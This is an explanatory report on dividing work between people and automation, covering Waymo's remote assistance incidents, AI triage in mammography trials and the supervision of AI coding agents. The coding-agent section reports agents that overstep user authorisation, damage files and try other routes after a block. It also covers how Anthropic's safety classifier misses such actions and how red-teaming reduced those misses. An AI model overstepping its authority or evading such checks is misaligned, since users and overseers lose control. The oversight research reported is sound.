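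The marked region solves the problem only for blackouts. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Both thought companies should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. The case for that is strong, because the confirmation check failed because the fleet grew, while the check itself stayed the same. Backup staff would help less if an earthquake also cut the wireless links, since the cars would then have to clear the road on their own.

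### The Austin school bus

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met an oncoming school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs what followed from video.

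1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so the software's first response was better than theirs. The remote worker it consulted made the mistake, much like the people in Ciancarini and Pareschi's account who override strong chess engines.

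The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No" or what was on the agent's screen, but a designer could correct some faults in the question without knowing either. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" could apply to either part. The agent may have had the usual video, but the wording did not mention a stop arm or red lights, that the car had stopped because of them, or that it would drive on after a "No".

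A wrong "No" is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", since it could kill a child rather than make a car wait a little longer. It would be safer to ask whether the stop arms have folded and the lights have gone out, allow "cannot tell" as an answer, and keep the car stopped unless the agent confirms both. If the agent's answer contradicts what the cameras show, a second agent could check it.

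Extra checks caused the trouble in San Francisco, but a check about school buses would add little work for the agents. Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, which is few compared with the fleet's more than 400,000 weekly trips. A company can ask agents for a second opinion when a question is rare and a wrong answer would be dangerous, and save their time by dropping confirmations that the software hardly needs.

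Retraining would be a weaker remedy. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires further training, but the next agent would still receive the same question. Waymo also measures agents on both speed and accuracy, which may discourage them from double-checking their answers.

The incident also shows a limit to the software's final authority. Every company told Markey that its vehicles would reject unsafe advice. A car can do that when the advice conflicts with something it detects clearly, such as a cyclist in the proposed path. In Austin the car requested advice because it was uncertain about the signals, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer and accepted a person's mistake, the reverse of automation bias.

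### The recall and the later violations

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software is designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. The software then classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Waymo corrected this in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December.

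That correction applied to the car's own reasoning, so it could not prevent the January incident, in which the car moved after a remote agent answered its question. Testing the software alone would therefore not show whether the car and its remote agents were safe together around school buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the correction. The agency will look for the causes, and has not said how many of the later incidents involved remote staff. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

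Waymo had earlier defended its record by comparing it with that of human drivers. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had led to a collision and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo had at least two dozen, but people drive far more cars in Austin than Waymo does, so a fair comparison also needs the number of school buses each group met. The school district had asked for a simpler division of work, with the robotaxis kept off the road while its buses were running, and said that Waymo refused. The NTSB expected its investigation to take 12 to 14 months from January 2026, so its findings on the probable cause are due in early 2027.

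### Whether remote staff are driving

Koopman argued in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the agents do more than advise, because someone who tells a car the colour of a traffic light does part of the driving, even without touching the controls. Waymo had called an agent's answer just one additional input, and Koopman replied that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

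Of the four stages of automation, the agent in Austin handled analysis by interpreting the scene, and the software decided and acted. Waymo is right that its agents do not steer, but their answers can determine where the car goes, as Koopman says. Koopman's point matters more for safety, because the software acted on the agent's mistaken analysis. He thought the label was less important than whether the car and its remote assistants are acceptably safe together.

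Waymo's best evidence on that question is its crash record. Over its first 127 million driverless miles, it reported 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas. That figure reflects any help the agents gave as well as the software's driving. It is less informative about incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance or passes a bus without hitting anyone, because these don't count as crashes.

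*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concentrated on who the agents are. It criticised Waymo for using agents abroad who do not need an American driving licence, and also raised concerns about differences in transmission delay. Neither concern explains much about the two failures. The Austin agent was in Michigan, and an extra tenth of a second makes little difference to a stationary car when the answer takes several seconds. Markey's stronger points are his doubts about whether cars will reject bad advice and his complaint that no company disclosed how often its cars request advice. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on legislation.

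Regulators have moved fastest on emergencies. California adopted rules in April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. This requirement addresses the hotline that kept San Francisco's dispatchers on hold, but not the queue of cars waiting for agents. In July, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, and later that month it began work on new guidance that will cover remote assistance, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

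The dispute over who is driving could also have legal consequences. FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* described a House bill on driverless trucks, introduced in May. The bill would require remote assistants who perform the driving task to hold a commercial driving licence and work in the United States. If, as Aurora maintains, its specialists only give advice, the licence rule would not apply to them, but under Koopman's argument it would apply to anyone whose answer supplies part of the driving.

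## Breast-cancer screening: which images people read

Robotaxi software determines when to involve a person, so people handle only a small part of the driving. In European breast screening, by contrast, people started out doing all the reading, with two radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) examining every woman's X-rays. Most of those images show no cancer, so a programme that adds AI has to decide which images still need two readers, which need one, and whether some need none. Researchers have tested several ways of dividing the reading in studies of hundreds of thousands of women, which makes screening one of the best-documented cases of function allocation.

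### Two readers and a conference

At a screening in Germany, each woman has four mammograms, or breast X-rays, and two radiologists read them independently. If either finds something suspicious, they meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women through this process. Of every 1,000, about 42 went back for tests, 10 had a biopsy and 6 had cancer.

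European guidelines recommend double reading because it catches more cancers, but several countries lack the radiologists to sustain it, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The readers look at hundreds of images a week and rarely find anything, and Mackworth found that attention fades in this kind of work. Even two readers miss cancers, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* puts the German programme's detection rate for 2011 to 2016 at about 70 to 72 per cent.

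AI can enter this process in several places:

- **As a third opinion.** Two radiologists read as before, and the AI can send an examination to the consensus conference even if neither of them picked it out. This can find more cancers but saves no reading.
- **As one of the two readers.** The AI replaces a radiologist. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled about 4 per cent fewer women. The difference in cancers was small enough to be chance, but it ruled out a substantial loss.
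- **As a sorter.** The AI gives each examination a risk score, which determines how many people read it.

Sorting assigns reading one examination at a time, whereas the allocations in control rooms and cockpits assign a whole function to either people or machines.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on sorting comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI). It ran at four sites in southwest Sweden, which *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists as Malmö, Lund, Landskrona and Trelleborg. Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to a process with AI:

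1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read an examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read one that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score, and on examinations that scored 8 or more they also saw marks on the suspicious areas.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of the examinations went to a single reader. For every 100 women, that means 90 single readings, plus 20 readings for the ten examinations with two readers. The total is 110 readings instead of the usual 200, which would cut the work by 45 per cent, close to the 44.2 per cent measured in the trial.

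The table's figures for cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review. The other rows come from the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
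| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got the all-clear) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

False alarms were therefore equally common in both groups, at about 1.5 per cent of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the same figure from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Recalls were slightly more common with AI, at 2.2 per cent against 2.0, but more of the recalled women had cancer.

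Cancers that appear between screenings, called interval cancers, are the most important test of a process that removes readers, because they include the ones the readers missed. The MASAI trial tested whether using AI would raise their rate by more than 20 per cent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, or roughly 82 women against 93, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the process passed. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that interval cancers fell. A press text carried by ecancer stated that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12 per cent, which presents an uncertain estimate as an established effect.

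The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it needs some unpacking. Using the rates per 1,000 women:

- sensitivity = found at screening ÷ (found at screening + interval cancers)
- with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

About two-thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, since sensitivity would still have reached 78.4 per cent if interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000 women. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening or later, or would never have caused harm. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the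 surrounding tissue and carry a greater risk of overdiagnosis. This suggests that overdiagnosis is not the main explanation for the extra cancers.

Screening thus found more cancers with fewer readings by people. This supports the claim that process matters, though the trial changed the process and added a capable machine at the same time. Gommers and colleagues tested sorting, scores and marks as one package. Sorting alone only removes a reader, so the extra cancers probably came from the scores and marks, which showed the remaining readers where to look hardest.

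### PRAIM and its safety net

PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, used AI differently. It ran at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023, with software from Vara, a company whose staff took part in the research. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57 per cent of the total, as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5 per cent. The radiologist first read these images without help, and an alert appeared only if they judged the examination unsuspicious. It marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The remaining examinations got neither a tag nor an alert.

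Radiologists committed to an answer before they saw the alert, so they could not simply rely on it. Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the alert appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women had cancer, about one for every eleven alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be slightly too strong, since the second radiologist could have caught some of them.

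After statistical correction, 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with almost the same number of recalls. In-situ cancers made up more than half of the increase, rising from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. Data on interval cancers would help to settle the question, but the 2025 results did not include them.

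The correction was necessary because the women were not randomly assigned to groups. Radiologists chose whether to open each examination in the AI viewer, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the list. Some read the tagged examinations there and switched to their old software for the rest, so the control group received more of the suspicious examinations. These radiologists switched because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because annotations from different viewers did not display properly at the consensus conference.

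Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They gave more weight to examinations that had a similar chance of being in either group, given which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The uncorrected rates were 6.4 and 6.0, so the correction roughly doubled the apparent benefit. Reassuringly, a check with a sham intervention found almost no effect. But no correction can balance unrecorded factors, such as a radiologist's first glance at an image before choosing a viewer. MASAI used random assignment, which balances such factors on average, so it is stronger evidence that the AI process caused the difference.

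The same data may also show automation bias. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. The control group found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made readers less thorough, and Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it could reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The gap is weak evidence because there were so few cancers and because radiologists may have opened the more worrying tagged examinations in the other viewer.

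They also calculated what would have happened if no person had read the examinations tagged "normal". Reading would have fallen by 57 per cent and recalls by 15 per cent, while the programme would still have found 16.7 per cent more cancers than double reading without AI. But it would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. To find them, radiologists had recalled 1,905 women, about 95 for each cancer, compared with about 7 in the AI group as a whole. A programme could reasonably prefer to put that effort into the suspicious examinations, but it would have to accept missing some cancers that a person could have found.

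### When readers see the AI's answer

In both studies, radiologists saw AI output in a carefully chosen form. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of simply showing a suggestion beside the image. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so the readers had reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table are from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from RSNA, the journal's publisher.

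| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group chose the wrong category for more than half of the images with wrong suggestions. These figures exaggerate the harm AI would do in practice. Every reader had a suggestion for every image, so part of the gap reflects the benefit of correct suggestions. A wrong category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer, and a useful product should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40.

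*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, July 2026) describes a newer experiment that did include readings without AI. Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers assess mammograms first alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 per cent, and eye tracking showed that they looked at those images slightly less intently. False alarms did not mislead them in the same way. They cleared 39 per cent of the healthy women whom the tool had marked, up from 21 per cent without it. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a missing mark can be more dangerous than a wrong one. This matters for sorting, because a cancer with a low score gets only one reader, who also knows that the score is low.

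According to RSNA, Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the AI is and teaching them how it reasons. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tried something similar with 227 radiologists and chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the AI's probability for each condition, figures on its past accuracy, and 50 worked examples. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. Their reports moved towards its predictions, but on average they did no better with it than without it. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when it was uncertain. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy.

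To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist combines two pieces of evidence:

- log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. A perfect reasoner would have b = 1 and d = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that they had not already taken into account. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

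An example with invented numbers shows how these mistakes combine. A radiologist thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of disease. The AI gives a score four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. With the weights above, the radiologist raises the estimate to about 30 per cent. If the AI has picked up something the radiologist missed entirely, the estimate should be 50 per cent, so the radiologist has raised it too little. If the AI has only reacted to the same shadow that worried the radiologist, the estimate should have stayed at 20 per cent.

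A radiologist can give AI too little weight overall and still follow it when they should not, which partly reconciles this result with that of Dratsch and colleagues.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should usually give each image either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The AI would handle the cases in which it is confident, and an unassisted radiologist would read most of the uncertain ones. The split depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis compared with the cost of a radiologist's time. Even when they set the cost of a missed diagnosis extremely high, radiologists read only about half of the cases, mostly without AI. They calculated this policy from their experiment and did not try it in a hospital. They also measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five specialists, because many chest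 conditions have no definitive test. The conclusion would change if training could teach radiologists to combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence properly, since they would then often do best with the AI's help.

Their rule may need changing for mammograms, because MASAI's radiologists saw AI scores and still found more cancers. This may be because screening is largely a search for something small, and a mark on the image shows the reader where to check. A probability for a whole X-ray only gives them a number to weigh against their own estimate. PRAIM's safety net fits the rule better, since it showed readers the AI's answer only after they had given their own.

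### Readers who see fewer ordinary images

Sorting also changes what radiologists practise on. If the PRAIM programme had stopped showing people the examinations tagged as normal, the remaining examinations would have contained about 16 cancers per 1,000 instead of 6. Readers might stay more alert because there would be more to find, but they would also see far fewer healthy breasts and might become worse at recognising harmless variation. MASAI and PRAIM did not report how well their radiologists read without AI afterwards, so the closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

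Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths during colonoscopies. Zhou (2025) reviewed the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

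This looks like the loss of unpractised skill that Bainbridge described, but three months is a short time for experts to lose it. Zhou also pointed out that the patients before and after differed, that it was unclear how the researchers had selected them, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant.

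In their letter *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the finding but disputed its interpretation. They argued that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses. They had also raised the possibility that working with AI makes doctors worse without it, which would lower the control group's performance in AI trials and make the AI look better than it is. This could have affected PRAIM, because most of its radiologists read for both groups.

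In a longer study, Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre over three years and found no loss of skill. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving in procedures without AI, while the weaker ones showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this reassuring but noted that the team included developers of the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners. Beginners are most at risk because they could come to depend on the AI before learning to search for themselves.

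Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. Both are easier in mammography than in colonoscopy, because a screening programme can reuse old images. It could add old examinations with known outcomes to each radiologist's ordinary work and hide the AI's score on them. The radiologists would keep practising on healthy breasts as well as cancers, and the programme could check, without putting any patient at risk, whether their unaided reading was getting worse.

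## Supervising AI coding agents: commands, plans and finished code

An AI coding agent writes and changes software when a person asks it to. Programmers who supervise one have a task much like a screening radiologist's, since they approve long runs of harmless commands while watching for one that would do damage. The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. In August 2026 the company moved most of the approving from the user to a second program by default on most of its subscription plans.

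### Three places to check an agent

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a login page that rejects valid passwords. The agent reads the relevant files and may write a plan. It then edits the code and runs commands, which are text instructions to the computer, such as one that starts the tests. If a test fails, the agent tries again. It can submit the result as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's shared code that other programmers can inspect before someone merges it. A person can check the plan, the commands and the finished code.

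| Check | What the person sees | What the check can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Each command, before it runs | Usually one line of text | Immediate damage, such as deleted data or a leaked password |
| The plan, before the work starts | A description in ordinary language | Work in the wrong direction |
| The finished change, before merging | The lines added and removed | Faulty code reaching users |

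Reviewing finished code comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm, because a command can delete a database without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who review code carefully may also approve an agent's actions carelessly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance.

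### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. That is level 5 on the ten-level scale.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so the figure does not prove that users were careless. Users' avoidance of the prompts is better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

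Practitioners describe the same habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people tend to underreport such lapses. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

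Knowing about the risks does not seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions this way.

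The prompts are also poor signifiers of what a command will do. Most show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code setup.py contains. The relief valve light at Three Mile Island had a similar fault, because it showed the command sent to the valve and not the valve's actual position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt had not shown what the command would do to the files.

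### The planted command

To measure how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the commands to its classifier, the program that now determines whether an action is safe enough to run.

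The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89 per cent. The classifier stopped 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that the testers stopped. The other entries in the table follow from those four counts.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
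| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the classifier and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent. That is 76 percentage points more than a person alone and about half a point more than the classifier alone. Adding a person to the classifier requires a prompt for every command.

The testers were also worse at catching the commands the classifier missed. They blocked 6 of these 116 commands (5.2 per cent), compared with 14.6 per cent of those the classifier caught. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise, so the testers added even less as a second check than their low success rate would suggest.

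People blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Mackworth's studies of attention would predict this decline. A coding agent can easily produce 50 prompts in a working day, so its user's rate would be closer to 5 per cent for much of that day.

### How the classifier replaced the prompt

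The new arrangement, called auto mode, sorts the agent's actions by how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the steps:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, run at once. So do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, but auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let almost any command through.
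2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the project's version history lets people inspect and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a slower check reasons about the action before deciding.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the person.

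The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might use them to persuade it, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on real cases.

Adding the slower check to the classifier's fast filter reduces unnecessary blocks but misses more dangerous actions. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of the harmless ones, while the full system blocked 0.4 per cent. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, the share missed rose from 6.6 per cent with the filter alone to 17 per cent with the full system. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. It also missed 5.7 per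 cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission, much as agents read too much into instructions. The company tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. It has since made other improvements. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system and recommended changes, after which the miss rate on its artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

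Anthropic advised in March that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" of high-stakes systems. The August announcement still recommends that people review changes to production infrastructure, the computers that run a live service. This does not contradict the experiment, because checking a few commands on a system you know well is a different task from clicking through dozens of prompts as a tester.

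### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, because an agent that works for hours without interruption is more useful. The August announcement advertises this benefit alongside the safety results. The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer whose own database is at risk would probably look harder at a command to delete it, so the 13.6 per cent probably understates what a motivated person can do. Real users may not do much better, though, because they have years of habit and other work to distract them.

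The planted commands were clearly dangerous, which made the task easier for both the testers and the classifier than many real cases. The classifier missed 17 per cent of real overreach in March, compared with 11 per cent in the experiment. Anthropic did not report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the experiment compares the testers and the classifier only on missed dangerous commands, not on false alarms.

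Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

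An independent experiment produced a much higher figure for people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching ones.

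Several differences could explain the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a session. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language, and the study took only about 11 minutes. The tasks differ in what counts as a failure too, since a participant might sensibly have wanted the lounge pass. Human detection therefore depends a good deal on the prompts, and 13.6 per cent is not a fixed limit. Even under these favourable conditions, people let through four in ten overreaching actions.

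Reducing the number of prompts did not help by itself. In a second group, a model approved 8 of the harmless actions and passed the other 10 actions, including all the overreach, to the person. These participants blocked 53.9 per cent of the overreach, no better than people who saw every action. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions when the agent was about to act, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Overall they blocked about 40 per cent. Writing the rules did not make people strict in applying them, though the comparison with the other groups is less secure because Yan assigned some of the third group later and without randomisation.

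### Why people look harder at plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its commands. One reason is that plans contain the problems developers most want to correct. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they intervene in an agent's work, 65 per cent said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 per cent said its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and 51 per cent said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky command.

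A plan also reaches the user once, in ordinary language, before the agent has spent much time on it. Rejecting the plan changes the whole approach, while rejecting a command may stop only one attempt. For example, an agent that is refused one command for deleting a folder might try another. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing a single action or the entire approach.

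However, the 39 per cent does not measure how well people detect danger. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another design, and Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans as it did in commands. A plan also cannot list every command the agent will need, so approving the plan settles the direction of the work, but the commands still need to be checked separately.

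Experienced users seem to have arrived at a similar division. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, they let the agent run without approving each step more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. They therefore monitor the agent instead of approving its steps, which has the drawbacks Bainbridge described. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 83 per cent said agents reduced their workload, yet 63 per cent found at least half of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding. The most demanding was reviewing code they had not written.

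### More code than reviewers can read

When an agent works with fewer interruptions, more finished code reaches the next person. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

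The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers each submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled.

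| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout the study. What grew was the number they approved in silence, which roughly doubled. A short calculation suggests that this accounts for most of the decline in commented reviews. If each reviewer can comment on a fixed number of changes, 1.5 times as many reviewers can comment on 1.5 times as many changes:

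- expected share with comments = 39% × 1.5 ÷ 3.1 = 19%

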